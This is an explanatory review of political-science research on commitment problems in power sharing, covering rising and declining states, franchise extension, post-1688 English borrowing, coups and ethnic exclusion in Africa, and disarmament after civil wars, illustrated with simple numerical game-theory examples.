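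In Yoder's view, this is why American observers struggled to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s. China had mostly cooperated with US-led institutions, but it would have had good reason to do so even if it planned to overturn them later. A friendly rising state can also look unfriendly. In the late nineteenth century, the United States kept its tariffs high while Britain maintained an open trading system. Britain could not easily tell whether the Americans opposed that system or were merely benefiting from it without contributing.

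A leader also can't easily fix the problem with a public promise. Voters often punish a leader who makes a threat and then backs down, which helps make threats believable. In the experiments that Yoder cites, voters punished leaders less, or not at all, for breaking a promise of restraint. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro add that greater power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so. They recommend that powerful states build a reputation for restraint, but a rising state may not have had much chance to do so yet.

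A rising party can send a stronger signal by giving up some of its growth. In Schram and Yoder's *Putting Yourself Out There*, the rising party first chooses how far to challenge the existing order, and this choice also determines how much power it gains. The declining party can then do nothing, take limited countermeasures or go to war. Holding back can show that the rising party's aims are modest, because an ambitious party would be giving up power it needs. Limited countermeasures prevent war in this model, much as containment does in *Hedging for Better Bets*.

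### Withdrawing to see what happens

The declining party can also give up power first. Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, argues that a declining state can learn about a rising state's intentions by withdrawing from a region where its presence has kept that state in check. A hostile rising state will be tempted to take advantage immediately, so cooperation after the withdrawal is better evidence of friendly intentions than cooperation before it.

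In the example, the growing untrustworthy party expected 4.88 from waiting and 4.56 from acting at once. Exploiting its partner in the first round was worth 4 to it. If the partner's withdrawal raises that value to 5.5, acting at once is worth 5.16, so the untrustworthy party no longer hides. The partner then learns whether the other side is hostile, but loses more in the first round if it is.

For this reason Yoder recommends withdrawing early, while the declining state is still strong enough to respond to what it learns. Governments usually withdraw only as a last resort, when they have few ways left to respond. *The Uncertainty of Decline* applies the argument to two cases with opposite results. Britain pulled back from the Western Hemisphere, and its relations with the United States improved. The United States withdrew from Eastern Europe after the Second World War, and the Cold War followed.

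*The false peril of great power retrenchment* (Graefrath, 2024) disputes the conventional view that rivals regularly exploit a great power's withdrawal. The dissertation *To co-opt or to coerce?* finds that after a great power stopped protecting weaker states, many of their adversaries gave them territory instead of seizing it. That makes withdrawal look less dangerous, but it makes the rival's response harder to interpret. An adversary may offer land to win over a state that has just lost its protector, and a hostile rising power could have the same motive. The declining state would then see generous behavior from a rival it still had reason to fear.

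## What stops a party from taking back the power it gave up?

If a party cannot take back the power it gave up, others have less need to trust it. Most research on this question is about rulers and their domestic opponents, because a ruler who allows a parliament can usually close it again.

Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, use a strict definition of power sharing, which requires that breaking the deal harm the party that breaks it. The well-paid public jobs that Saudi Arabia gives its citizens in return for staying out of politics do not qualify, because citizens cannot stop the government from cutting them later. A seat in a parliament that controls the budget does qualify, even if it pays no better than one of those jobs.

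Once an institution such as a parliament gives the opposition a share of the benefits, the opposition keeps receiving it until the ruler makes the effort to stop it. Without the institution, the opposition would have to organize a revolt, or at least threaten one, each time it wanted a share.

### Why the rich might extend the vote

In the nineteenth century, many Western governments gave the vote to people who later used it to tax the rich. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich allowed this because the poor, who could threaten a revolution only now and then, had no reason to believe a promise the rich made under threat.

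Suppose 80% of people are poor and earn 50 a year each, while the other 20% earn 300. The government can tax everyone at the same rate and divide the money equally. The rate cannot go above 40%, because people would then switch to work that the government cannot tax. A revolution would destroy just over half of the economy and leave the rest to the poor.

| Situation | Poor person's yearly income | Rich person's yearly income |
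|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | 50 | 300 |
| Tax of 40% | 70 | 220 |
| After a revolution | 60 | 0 |

In most years the poor are too disorganized to revolt, and the rich set the tax at zero. Each year there is a 5% chance of a crisis that makes a revolution possible. In a crisis, the rich can offer the full 40% tax, but everyone knows they will cancel it once the danger has passed. With δ = 0.9, a poor person who accepts can expect the equivalent of only 52.9 a year, counting this crisis and all later ones. A revolution is worth 60 a year, so the poor revolt.

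If the rich extend the vote instead, the poor, who are the majority, set the tax at 40% every year. The poor get 70, which is better for them than a revolution, and the rich keep 220 instead of losing everything.

In the model, if crises came in more than 44% of years, the rich could keep the peace without extending the vote, because the poor could expect another payment soon. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state long before it got real democracy. Greater inequality raises the 44% threshold. If the poor earned 40 and the rich 340, temporary payments would be enough only if crises came in more than 81% of years.

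Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected the original result in a paper with the same title. Suppose crises come in 20% of years. If the poor expect never to get the vote, payments in crises are worth 55.6 to them, which is too little to prevent a revolt. But if they are sure to get the vote in the next crisis, accepting one more payment is worth almost 65, which is enough to make them wait. The rich are then tempted to postpone the reform in each crisis, and the poor can't be sure it will ever come. The rich will therefore probably delay sometimes, and the poor will sometimes revolt.

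*Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) responds to the correction by letting the rich choose how much power to give up. Paine (2024) points out in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* that the difficulty then disappears in the standard model. The rich can concede just enough to prevent a revolt, so the poor gain nothing by waiting for a later offer.

The 2000 model assumes that the rich cannot withdraw the vote. In the example, democracy costs each rich person 80 a year, which has a present value of 800 when δ = 0.9. Each would therefore pay up to 800 for a coup that ended democracy permanently. In a later book, Acemoglu and Robinson allow for coups, and the vote is then a credible concession only if a coup is expensive enough.

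Power that has been given up can be taken back, as happened in France. The revolution of 1848 brought in universal male suffrage, but in 1850 new restrictions took the vote away from 2.8 million men. Louis Napoleon, the president, seized power in a coup the following year.

### Did fear of revolution extend the vote?

Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, opposed universal suffrage. He told Parliament in 1831 that the aim of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The Great Reform Act of 1832 moved seats to the growing industrial cities and gave the vote to more owners and tenants of property.

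*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck 2015) tested whether violence had built support for the act. Farm laborers began the Swing riots in Kent in August 1830, and the riots spread across the English countryside along the main roads. Most took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck counted how many of the 2,818 recorded riots occurred within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies.

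Pro-reform candidates gained more seats where there had been more riots nearby. On the most cautious estimate, the riots account for about half of the national rise in these candidates' share of seats, and on others they account for all of it. The riots do not predict the results of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them, so the affected places had not already been more favorable to reform.

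*What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) examines the vote of March 1831, when the reform bill survived by 302 votes to 301. Peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform seem to have played an important part in how members of Parliament voted, and some members expected their own areas to gain seats. Urban violence had some influence, but rural violence did not.

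Even if fear did produce the act, the act fits the model poorly, because the farm laborers who had rioted did not get the vote. The share of the English population that could vote rose only from 2–3% to 4–6%. In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, a reform this limited does not work as a commitment, because the poor still cannot set taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest adding a middle class to the model to explain gradual extensions of the vote.

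The reform of 1867 fits better. It followed an economic downturn and riots in London's Hyde Park, and it made workers the majority in every urban constituency. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, although a rise over 60 years could have many causes. In Sweden and Germany, full democracy came amid the unrest at the end of the First World War.

A rival explanation is that politicians extended the vote to win elections. Benjamin Disraeli, whose Conservative government passed the 1867 reform, had helped defeat a milder Liberal version the year before. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives lost the next election, and that their reform enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns but only 45% in the counties, where they were strongest. They think both parties saw reform as inevitable and tried to limit the damage to themselves.

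The theory seems less general when more countries are considered. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined 270 episodes of democratization since 1800 and compared them with several theories in which rulers deliberately give up power. Depending on how he defined democratization, 22–39% of cases fitted at least one of these theories. In 67–85% of cases, rulers made mistakes that helped bring about democracy, such as calling a referendum they then lost. He also cites a study by David Art of 16 Western cases, which found significant evidence in only two that fear of revolution had driven reform.

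Treisman often found unrest before democratization, but few cases matched the rest of Acemoglu and Robinson's account. But his definition of a mistake is broad, covering any choice that was worse for the regime's survival than a feasible alternative, even if the ruler could not have known this. A case can also involve both a mistake and a deliberate concession. Spain counts as a mistake because Franco's circle entrusted power to men who did not share its aims, although those men then negotiated democracy deliberately.

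If Treisman is right, many democracies provide little evidence about whether a ruler can bind himself, because in up to half of his cases democracy came only after somebody had forced the old rulers out.

### England's debts after 1688

A ruler can also want limits on his power because they let him borrow. In 1672 Charles II of England stopped payments to many of his creditors, and nobody could make him resume them. If lenders want an average return of 5% and think there is a 10% chance that the king will repay nothing, they will charge him almost 17%. If limits on his power reduce that chance to 1%, they will charge about 6%.

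Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made it risky for the king to break his commitments. Parliament had removed one king and invited in another. According to Meng and colleagues, the main provisions were that Parliament met regularly, controlled military funding, and passed budgets that lasted only one year. If Parliament refused to pass a new budget, the king could not fall back on the old one. A king who cheated his lenders therefore risked having no money for his army.

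North and Weingast's main evidence is that the government could suddenly borrow far more. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. It paid 14% interest on a large loan in 1693, but only about 3% by the 1730s.

Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh challenged this account in 2006, finding that interest rates on British government debt stayed high for decades after 1688 and moved with wars and political instability. If lenders had believed in the new constitution from the start, they should have accepted lower rates much sooner. The growth of the debt is still hard to explain if lenders thought nothing had changed, but England also had a new reason to borrow because it was at war with France from 1689. The evidence fits a gradual gain in credibility better than a sudden one.

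A parliament can also restrain a ruler by helping his supporters act together. Suppose a king depends on ten barons. If he refuses to pay one of them and the others never hear of it, he loses only that baron's support. If the barons meet regularly, they can agree that all ten will abandon the king if he cheats any of them. Meng and colleagues describe a model by Roger Myerson in which a ruler benefits from allowing such meetings, because his supporters will not fight for him unless they expect him to pay.

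*Guarding the Guardians* argues that sharing power makes laws credible because it gives more people a reason to defend the existing order, whatever positions those people hold. In its model, better investment opportunities encourage rulers to share power, because doing so gives investors more confidence that nobody will seize their property.

### When institutions are weak

Rulers may be able to keep a deal from taking effect instead of breaking it openly. In Sudan, the military promised in 2019 to hold elections within 39 months, but it was still in power in 2022.

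In *Power sharing with weak institutions*, Powell (2024) studies an elite that faces an occasional threat, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. The elite offers the opposition a lasting share of the benefits, but after the opposition accepts, the elite can spend effort on blocking the deal before it takes effect. Powell measures the weakness of institutions by the elite's return to undermining the deal, which is how much an extra unit of effort raises the chance of blocking it. The return is close to zero if courts and officials will carry out the agreement whatever the elite does, and high if the elite can replace the officials who are organizing an election.

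A larger offer may not persuade the opposition, because the elite has more reason to block the deal when it has promised more, and it cannot credibly promise not to try. Suppose the elite promises the opposition a share S of all future benefits, and the chance that it blocks the deal is kS, where k is higher when institutions are weaker. The opposition gets nothing if the deal is blocked, so its expected share is S(1 − kS). It will revolt if that share is below 0.4.

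| Weakness of institutions (k) | Smallest promise that prevents a revolt | Chance that the elite blocks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 28% |
| 0.8 | None | – |

In the last row, the best offer to the opposition is a share of 62.5%, which the elite would block half the time, so it is worth only about 31%. A larger promised share would be worth even less, because the elite would try so much harder to block it. The two sides therefore fight, even though both might prefer a 40% share that the elite was certain to honor.

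This simplified example reproduces two of Powell's main results. Bargaining fails if institutions are too weak, and agreements that succeed under weak institutions give the opposition more power. He also finds that the amount of power the elite shares depends on what happened earlier and does not consistently rise or fall as threats become more frequent.

Most formal models of power sharing find that an elite gives away as little permanent power as it can and makes up the rest with temporary payments. Paine's *A comment on Powell and formal models of power sharing* (2024) shows that this result holds only if institutional reform has some downside. Otherwise, permanent and temporary concessions are perfect substitutes.

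Suppose an opposition needs an average of 0.4 a year to stay peaceful, threats come in half of all years, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Starting from a year with a threat, the elite could pay about 0.73 in each threatened year and nothing in the others. It could also guarantee 0.2 every year and add about 0.36 in threatened years, or guarantee 0.4 every year and add nothing. Each plan leaves the elite with an average of 0.6, so it has no reason to prefer the smallest guarantee. The choice does matter if setting up a parliament is expensive or gives the opposition a better chance of winning a revolt.

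Paine also questions how these models should represent institutional strength, and suggests ways to model credible commitments where institutions are weak. A ruler may be unable to block a reform at first but later get chances to reverse it by replacing ministers or ignoring the courts, so a deal that passes Powell's test could still fail years later.

Luo (2023) objects in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* that such models take the strength of institutions as given instead of explaining it. In Luo's own model, which has no institutions, the ruler occasionally gets a chance to seize more power, and the opposition occasionally gets a chance to fight. If both expect the opposition to fight once the ruler passes a certain limit, the ruler may prefer to stop there.

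Many different limits can work, so the two sides need to agree on one. If each suspects the other of bad intentions, they may fight even though a peaceful arrangement is possible. In Luo's model, sharing power is impossible if the ruler could become almost unbeatable, because seizing power would then be too tempting.

Some institutions do become strong independently of the leader. Meng and colleagues report that a ruling party founded by a sitting president usually serves his personal interests, and many such parties do not outlast their founder. A party that existed before it took power is more likely to restrain the leader, because its members do not owe their positions to him.

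### When a small concession grows

An elite may also refuse to share power because it fears that the institution will be too strong. Suppose a limited reform would leave the elite with 60% of the benefits and repression would leave it with 50%, so it should choose the reform. Now suppose there is an even chance that the opposition will use its new position to demand more and reduce the elite's share to 30%. The reform is then worth 45% on average, and the elite will choose repression.

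Meng and colleagues call this the snowball effect. They describe a model by James Fearon and Patrick Francois in which a departing elite writes a constitution that protects its privileges. The new government respects the constitution as long as the elite could still stage a coup. But after years out of office, the elite loses its influence over the army, and the government can rewrite the constitution. An elite that foresees this may never agree to a transition. The opposition would like to promise restraint, but like a rising state, it cannot commit to keeping that promise.

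British reform went much further than Earl Grey intended. The 1867 act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and an 1884 act doubled that. *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan) finds that people in areas that gained representation in 1832 began to send more petitions, partly because they were better organized. The first reform therefore seems to have strengthened the pressure for later ones. Each later reform also followed unrest of its own, so the first reform was not the only cause.

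One concession can lead to others until a ruler loses power, but this may not happen in most cases. Treisman finds that concessions that got out of control probably contributed to 8–12% of democratizations, including the one that began under Gorbachev. His sample leaves out rulers who made small concessions and kept their power, so the risk from any one concession could be considerably lower.

### Institutions or outsiders?

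If a ruler controls the courts, an outsider may be better able to enforce a deal. From the 1890s to the 1960s, the Democratic Party dominated the state governments of the American South by keeping many people, especially Black citizens, from voting. The states could not dismiss the judges of the US Supreme Court, and defying them would have had serious consequences, so the states could not simply ignore the court when it struck down whites-only primary elections in 1944.

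But those governments had suppressed the vote for the previous half century under the same constitution. An outside guarantor restrains a ruler only if it is willing to act. Suppose the ruler would gain 0.3 by breaking a deal, and the guarantor could respond by imposing a loss of 0.5. The ruler will keep the deal only if he thinks the guarantor is at least 60% likely to respond. Intervention is expensive and the guarantor's interests may change, so the guarantor has a commitment problem too.

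A domestic institution can deal with small violations that no foreign government would send troops to correct, such as an unpaid salary or a rigged local election. But the ruler may be able to take it over. Still, even a dictator's courts sometimes rule against him, and he may obey because ignoring them would frighten investors. In China, the rule of law is stronger in regions where foreign investors dominate, according to research by Yuhua Wang that Meng and colleagues cite. Foreigners can move their money elsewhere, so officials have more to lose by mistreating them.

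Roessler and Ohls, in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, think scholars have overemphasized formal institutions and outside mediators. They argue that rival groups share control of a weak state when each can threaten the other. A large group that lives near the capital, for example, is well placed to revolt if the ruler excludes it. Its strength protects the deal even if no court or foreign government will, but could also help the group overthrow the ruler.

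## Can sharing power make the recipient more dangerous?

Sharing power can solve the ruler's commitment problem but create one for the recipient. A recipient strong enough to defend its share of power may also be strong enough to take the ruler's. It can promise to use its new strength only in defense, but the ruler has no more reason to believe this than the recipient had to believe the ruler's promises.

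Meng and colleagues use the post of defense minister as an example. The minister deals directly with the officers who command the troops, so he can threaten a coup if the ruler tries to dismiss him. But those officers could also help him overthrow a ruler who has kept every promise. Dictators often keep the post for themselves or give it to members of their own party.

Chad shows how this can go wrong. Paine describes a 1979 agreement that divided the presidency, vice presidency and defense ministry among the three main warring parties and called for them to merge their armies. Before the merger, the defense minister, Hissène Habré, attacked the government with his troops, and by 1982 he had won. Habré had commanded an army before he became minister, so we cannot tell how much the post added to the danger. But giving up his troops would have left him with little protection if the other parties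 broke the deal.

Sometimes a recipient becomes a threat much later. Medieval kings had little cash, so they rewarded their supporters with land, which became hereditary. The Capetian dynasty took the French throne in the tenth century and for centuries was weaker than the most powerful duchies, such as Burgundy. In Iraq, the Kurds' militia made it harder for the government to cancel their regional autonomy. When wars weakened the government in 1991 and 2003, the Kurds already had their own army and administration, which helped them break away in practice.

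### Why a ruler may prefer a revolt

Paine studies the dilemma in a model similar to the one Acemoglu and Robinson used to explain the extension of the vote. A ruler and an opposition divide benefits worth 1 every year, but the opposition can revolt only in some years. When it can, the ruler may offer a temporary payment, a permanent share of the benefits, or both. A permanent share also raises the opposition's chance of winning a revolt, which Paine calls the threat-enhancing effect.

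Peaceful power sharing requires three conditions:

- The opposition would revolt if the ruler never shared power. Otherwise he has no reason to share it.
- The opposition prefers the best available deal to a revolt.
- The ruler prefers sharing power to facing a revolt.

Most earlier models build in the last condition by assuming that the ruler would certainly lose a revolt, but in Paine's model he may win.

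Suppose the opposition can revolt in 10% of years and would win 60% of the time. A revolt permanently destroys a quarter of all benefits, the winner keeps the rest, and the discount factor δ is 0.85. Revolting is worth an average of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 a year to the opposition and 0.3 to the ruler. Without sharing power, the ruler can offer at most all the benefits in the years when the opposition can revolt. That is worth only about 0.24 a year to the opposition, so it revolts.

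Now suppose that sharing any amount of power raises the opposition's chance of winning to 80%. A later revolt would be worth 0.6 to it, so the ruler must concede that much and can keep 0.4. He could do this by guaranteeing the opposition about 48% of the benefits every year and handing over the rest whenever it can revolt. If sharing power did not strengthen the opposition, a guarantee of 28% would be enough. The ruler still shares power, because keeping 0.4 is better for him than a revolt.

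If sharing power raises the opposition's chance of winning to 95%, the ruler has to concede 0.71 and keeps only 0.29. He does better by refusing and fighting while the opposition is weaker. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the opposition 0.6 and the ruler 0.4 to fighting, but the opposition cannot commit to accept 0.6 once it is able to demand 0.71. The ruler faces the same problem as a declining party, except that his own concession would cause the decline.

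In general, the ruler refuses the concession if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the opposition's chance of winning and d is the share of benefits that a revolt destroys. Powell's condition for war between very patient parties has the same form, but patience is not needed here because the concession shifts power immediately. If a revolt would destroy a quarter of all benefits, the ruler will accept an increase of up to 33 percentage points in the opposition's chance of winning. He will accept only 11 points if it would destroy a tenth, and any increase if it would destroy at least half.

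The ruler's choice also depends on how much he values staying in office. Paine's ruler is willing to risk his position because he cares about his total benefits over time. A ruler who cared most about political survival, as scholars often assume leaders do, would share power even in the 95% case, because the deal would keep him in office, while he would have only a 40% chance of surviving a revolt. A ruler who expected to be executed after losing would accept much worse terms than Paine's ruler does.

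### Why the opposition may wait

Even a ruler who is willing to share power may delay doing so. Suppose the opposition can revolt in 20% of years instead of 10%, and sharing power would raise its chance of winning from 60% to 80%. Revolting now is still worth 0.45 a year to the opposition. If it instead accepts a temporary payment now and is sure the ruler will share power at the next opportunity, it can expect 0.47, so it prefers to wait.

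This tempts the ruler to offer only a payment, but he can't do so every time, because an opposition that expected never to share power would revolt. Under Paine's assumptions, the only equilibrium has both sides acting unpredictably. With these numbers, the ruler shares power 76% of the time when the opposition is able to revolt. Otherwise he offers only a payment, and the opposition revolts after 57% of those offers. The opposition therefore revolts about 13% of the time when it is able to.

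In Acemoglu and Robinson's corrected model, the rich were similarly tempted to delay, but not if they could concede just enough power to prevent a revolt. In Paine's model the temptation returns, because even the smallest concession that would prevent a revolt leaves the opposition stronger than before, which makes a future deal worth waiting for. The opposition would do better if it could commit to revolting whenever the ruler offered only money, because the ruler would then share power immediately and there would be no revolt.

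### When a stronger opposition keeps the peace

In the cases above, the ruler cannot cancel the deal. Paine also considers a ruler who can sometimes cancel it in years when the opposition cannot revolt. The opposition's extra strength may then help secure peace, because its own troops or allies in the army can stop him from canceling.

In the table, the opposition can again revolt in 10% of years. The best deal is a promise of all the benefits, though the ruler may later break that promise.

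| Opposition's chance of winning a revolt | Chance that it can block cancellation in a quiet year | Best deal for the opposition | Value of a revolt to the opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.43 | 0.45 | Opposition revolts |
| 80% | 75% | 0.55 | 0.60 | Opposition revolts |
| 80% | 90% | 0.75 | 0.60 | Peace |
| 95% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.71 | Ruler refuses to share |

In the first row, the ruler could cancel a deal so easily that the opposition would reject even a promise of everything. Raising the opposition's chance of winning to 80% helps only if it also becomes much better at defending the deal. The ruler then benefits too, because he keeps 0.4 instead of the 0.3 he expects from a revolt. If the opposition becomes too strong, he will not share power at all.

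The peace in the third row may include long periods without power sharing. The ruler can cancel the deal about once every 11 years, and he always does. The opposition then waits an average of ten years until it can threaten a revolt and win back its share. Paine assumes that neither side's strategy depends on past betrayals, so the opposition does not punish the ruler by rejecting the next deal, though a real opposition might.

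The best recipient can therefore defend its own share but would have trouble taking the ruler's. Paine cites the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, which gave Congress control of a restricted national army while the states' militias kept much of their autonomy. A militia can resist the national government in its own state but can't necessarily seize the capital. Troops stationed in the capital would threaten the ruler more, even if they protected the recipient no better.

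### Power sharing as a duel

The game theorists Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour reach a more pessimistic result in *The Instability of Power Sharing*, which models power sharing as a duel in which either party may try to eliminate the other. A simple duel shows which assumptions can produce such a result.

Suppose A and B share power equally, and each may make one attempt to eliminate the other, with a 40% chance of success. They decide at the same time. If B holds back, A's expected share of power is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 if it attacks and 0.5 if it holds back. If B attacks, A's expected share is 0.42 if it also attacks and 0.3 if it holds back. Both therefore attack, and each has an expected share of 0.42 instead of the 0.5 it would have had if neither had attacked.

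This result assumes that a party that attacks and fails keeps its half. If it instead loses its share to a survivor that held back, attacking a peaceful B is worth only 0.4 to A, less than the 0.5 A gets if neither attacks. Even if A expects B to attack, A does better to hold back, because it has a 60% chance of surviving and taking everything. The attacks also stop if each one destroys more than about 29% of the benefits.

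Giving the parties more chances to retaliate does not have the same effect. Suppose that after a failed attack both sides keep attacking until at least one is gone. If A is very patient, it can still expect 0.625 from attacking first, because B may not survive to retaliate.

Plotters usually lose their posts after a failed coup, so a duel without punishment probably overstates the danger in most governments. It is more realistic when the recipient has an army that the ruler cannot defeat. A recipient is also dangerous when its share of the benefits is smaller than its chance of winning by force. If A receives only 20% of the benefits but has a 40% chance of eliminating B, it will attack even if it would lose everything by failing. A defense minister who receives a small share of the benefits might make a similar calculation.

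### Coups and civil wars in Africa

Many African rulers have excluded rival ethnic groups from government even though exclusion can lead to civil war. Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, attributes this exclusion to the commitment problem between leaders who jointly control a state's armed forces. None can be sure the others will not seize power, so each tries to protect himself, and the ruler may purge his partners before they can move against him.

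Roessler tested the argument by combining the Ethnic Power Relations dataset with his own data on the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions in sub-Saharan Africa. He found that excluding ethnic groups replaces the risk of a coup with the risk of a civil war. Rulers were also especially likely to exclude the co-conspirators who had helped them take power. In the first three years after a purge, these former allies and members of their ethnic groups were 16 times more likely to rebel than when they were at the top of the government.

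That figure does not apply to every excluded group, since former co-conspirators have already shown that they can organize a seizure of power. *The Dictator's Powersharing Dilemma* (2019), a draft of a later article by Paine, compares coups across a broader set of groups. In Roessler's data on African ethnic groups, it finds that groups with cabinet seats or similar positions were 2.2 times more likely than excluded groups to carry out a successful coup.

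A ruler may accept a much larger risk of rebellion to avoid a coup, because a coup can succeed within hours. A purge can therefore make sense for him even if it is disastrous for everyone else. Suppose, using invented rates, that excluding a group raises its chance of rebelling from 0.5% to 8% a year, and that one rebellion in ten succeeds. The ruler's annual risk of losing power to a rebellion rises by 0.75 percentage points. If exclusion also lowers the annual risk of a successful coup from 2.2% to 1%, he is safer overall, although his country is much more likely to have a civil war.

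Roessler's 2016 book adds interviews with political leaders to the statistics. *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa* (Bleck, 2020), a review, describes the book's account of Sudan, where President Omar al-Bashir and Ali Osman Taha feared that Hassan al-Turabi's network would take over the government. In the resulting split, the government lost local allies who had helped it contain an earlier rebellion in Darfur. Without them, it had less information about the region and less influence there, so a new rebellion was harder to stop.

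Purges can also weaken the army that has to fight the rebels. Jonathan Powell (2014) argues in *Trading coups for civil war* that leaders who guard against coups build up the forces that protect them from their own officers and give less attention to the regular troops needed against an insurgency. The people they purge may join or organize an armed opposition. So a ruler who takes power back from a dangerous partner may not recover all of it.

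Exclusion is associated with conflict outside Africa too. Among authoritarian regimes from 1945 to 2010, those that excluded ethnic groups making up at least a quarter of the population had armed conflict in 30% of years, compared with 15% for the others, according to the 2019 draft. But rulers do not choose whom to exclude at random. If they purge people they already suspect of plotting, some of those people would have rebelled anyway. Conversely, a ruler may bring a group into government when it is about to rebel, which would make sharing power look dangerous. Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* tries to address this problem by modeling the ruler's decision to share power and the risk of violence together.

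There is also evidence that leaders do not always have to choose between risking a coup and risking a civil war. *Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict*, which covers 137 states between 1946 and 2013, finds that bringing more dangerous, internally divided ethnic groups into government reduced the risk of armed conflict and had a negligible effect on coups. Roessler's trade-off may therefore be most severe in governments like the ones he studied, where leaders rely on personal networks in the army and institutions do little to restrain them.

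### When both sides are strong

If excluding a rival causes a civil war and including it invites a coup, the ruler has to decide which danger is greater. Roessler and Ohls think a power-sharing deal is self-enforcing only if both sides are strong. The ruler shares power because the rival is strong, and the rival has less reason to try to take everything because a successful coup would only start a civil war against a powerful opponent.

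The duel example shows why this might work. If B's supporters can still march on the capital after A eliminates B's leader, a successful attack no longer wins A everything. Suppose B's supporters would retake power half the time. Attacking a peaceful B would then be worth only 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 to A, even if a failed attack went unpunished, so A would gain nothing by attacking.

Roessler and Ohls measure a group's strength by its size and how close it lives to the capital. Bleck reports that when both sides are strong by this measure, they are more likely to share power and less likely to fight a civil war, but coups become more likely. Self-enforcing power sharing therefore makes civil war less likely but leaves the ruler at greater risk of a coup by his partners, which could itself lead to civil war.

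Paine objects that a rival's strength does not always persuade a ruler to share power. A large group can rebel more effectively, but it may also be better at staging a coup and keeping power afterwards. Suppose a group's chance of winning a rebellion rises from 10% to 30% as it grows, while its chance of a successful coup rises from 20% to 70%. Growth then gives the ruler another reason to keep the group out of power. In the 2019 draft, Paine uses this argument to explain why Angola's rulers did not share power after independence, even though exclusion made a rebellion likely.

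A small group may also get a share of power if it is already well placed to attack. In many former colonies, a minority that the colonial rulers had favored in the army could threaten a coup in response to a purge. Excluding such a group would not immediately remove the danger, so the ruler had less to gain from excluding it.

A common enemy can make the recipient less dangerous. Paine (2020), in *The Dictator's Power‐Sharing Dilemma*, points to Malaysia and South Africa, where threats from the wider population held the dictatorships together. Business leaders in Malaysia had reason to fear that a coup would help the communists, who would treat them worse than the government did. A common enemy has this effect only if the recipient would suffer from the enemy's victory. In 2011 the Egyptian army expected to do reasonably well if the protesters won, and it sided with them against the president.

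Shared experience may help as well. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, note that governments founded by victorious rebels usually last a long time, although their leaders share control of the military with other commanders. They think that years of fighting together make the commanders' promises more believable. These governments may also last because the movements behind them were unusually capable, since rebellions that failed never got to govern. Their durability suggests that armed partners do not always turn on each other, but Roessler's co-conspirators also took power together, and many ended up at war.

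Small concessions are not necessarily the safest. In a 2022 article on power sharing, Paine finds that raising a challenger's strength from low to intermediate can hasten the ruler's overthrow. A ruler who shares power cautiously may therefore create a new threat.

It can also be hard to tell whether a recipient is attacking or defending itself. De Bruin's *Power-sharing and the risks of coups in post-conflict settings* describes a November 1998 agreement in Guinea-Bissau that gave rebels half of the government's ministries. President João Bernardo Vieira then delayed parts of the deal, including the disarming of his presidential guard, and former rebels in the government overthrew him. Their new positions made the coup easier, but they also had reason to think that Vieira would not honor the agreement.

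People who lose power in a power-sharing deal can be dangerous, as well as those who gain it. In Burundi, a peace agreement required the largely Tutsi army to admit Hutus, and Tutsi soldiers expected to lose their jobs to make room for them. The plan provoked two coup attempts in 2001. A ruler who shares power with a former enemy therefore has to reassure the soldiers who have been protecting him, too.

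## Does power sharing keep the peace after civil wars?

Two countries that make peace can each keep an army, but a government and rebels who agree to live in one state eventually need a single army, so at least one side has to give up its own. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that this is why so few civil wars end by agreement. Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended through negotiation, compared with 20% of civil wars.

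### The danger of disarming

Disarming creates a sudden shift in power. Suppose a government and rebels are fighting over benefits worth 1 a year for ten years. Each has an even chance of winning, and fighting on would cause each side losses worth 1, so the rebels can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from war. An equal split would give them 5. But if they hand in their weapons after the first year, their chance of winning falls to 10%. Their losses from a new war would then exceed their expected gains, so the government could stop sharing and the rebels would have to accept it. The rebels can count on only the first year's benefits, worth at most 1, so they keep fighting.

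An outsider can solve the problem if it would force the government to keep sharing power. The rebels in the example will accept an equal split if they think the outsider is at least 78% likely to act. Walter thinks that real fighters would refuse even a plan that was 95% safe. The rebels in the example would refuse such a plan only if being betrayed after disarming were worse than losing on the battlefield by more than 15 years' worth of benefits. A group that expects a massacre might well think betrayal would be that much worse.

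Disarming in stages doesn't remove the danger, because at some point one side becomes too weak to defend itself and the other can wait for that moment to attack. New courts and police forces offer little protection at first, since former fighters from both sides run them.

Walter examined 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. In 17 of them the two sides held serious talks. She counted a settlement as successful if both sides had negotiated it and it ended the war for at least five years.

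| Wars with serious talks | Successful settlement | Victory for one side |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider guaranteed the settlement | 6 | 0 |
| No outside guarantee | 2 | 9 |

The two settlements that succeeded without a guarantee were in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. In both countries the parties had fought with peasant bands or hired tribes rather than their own armies, so they had little to disarm.

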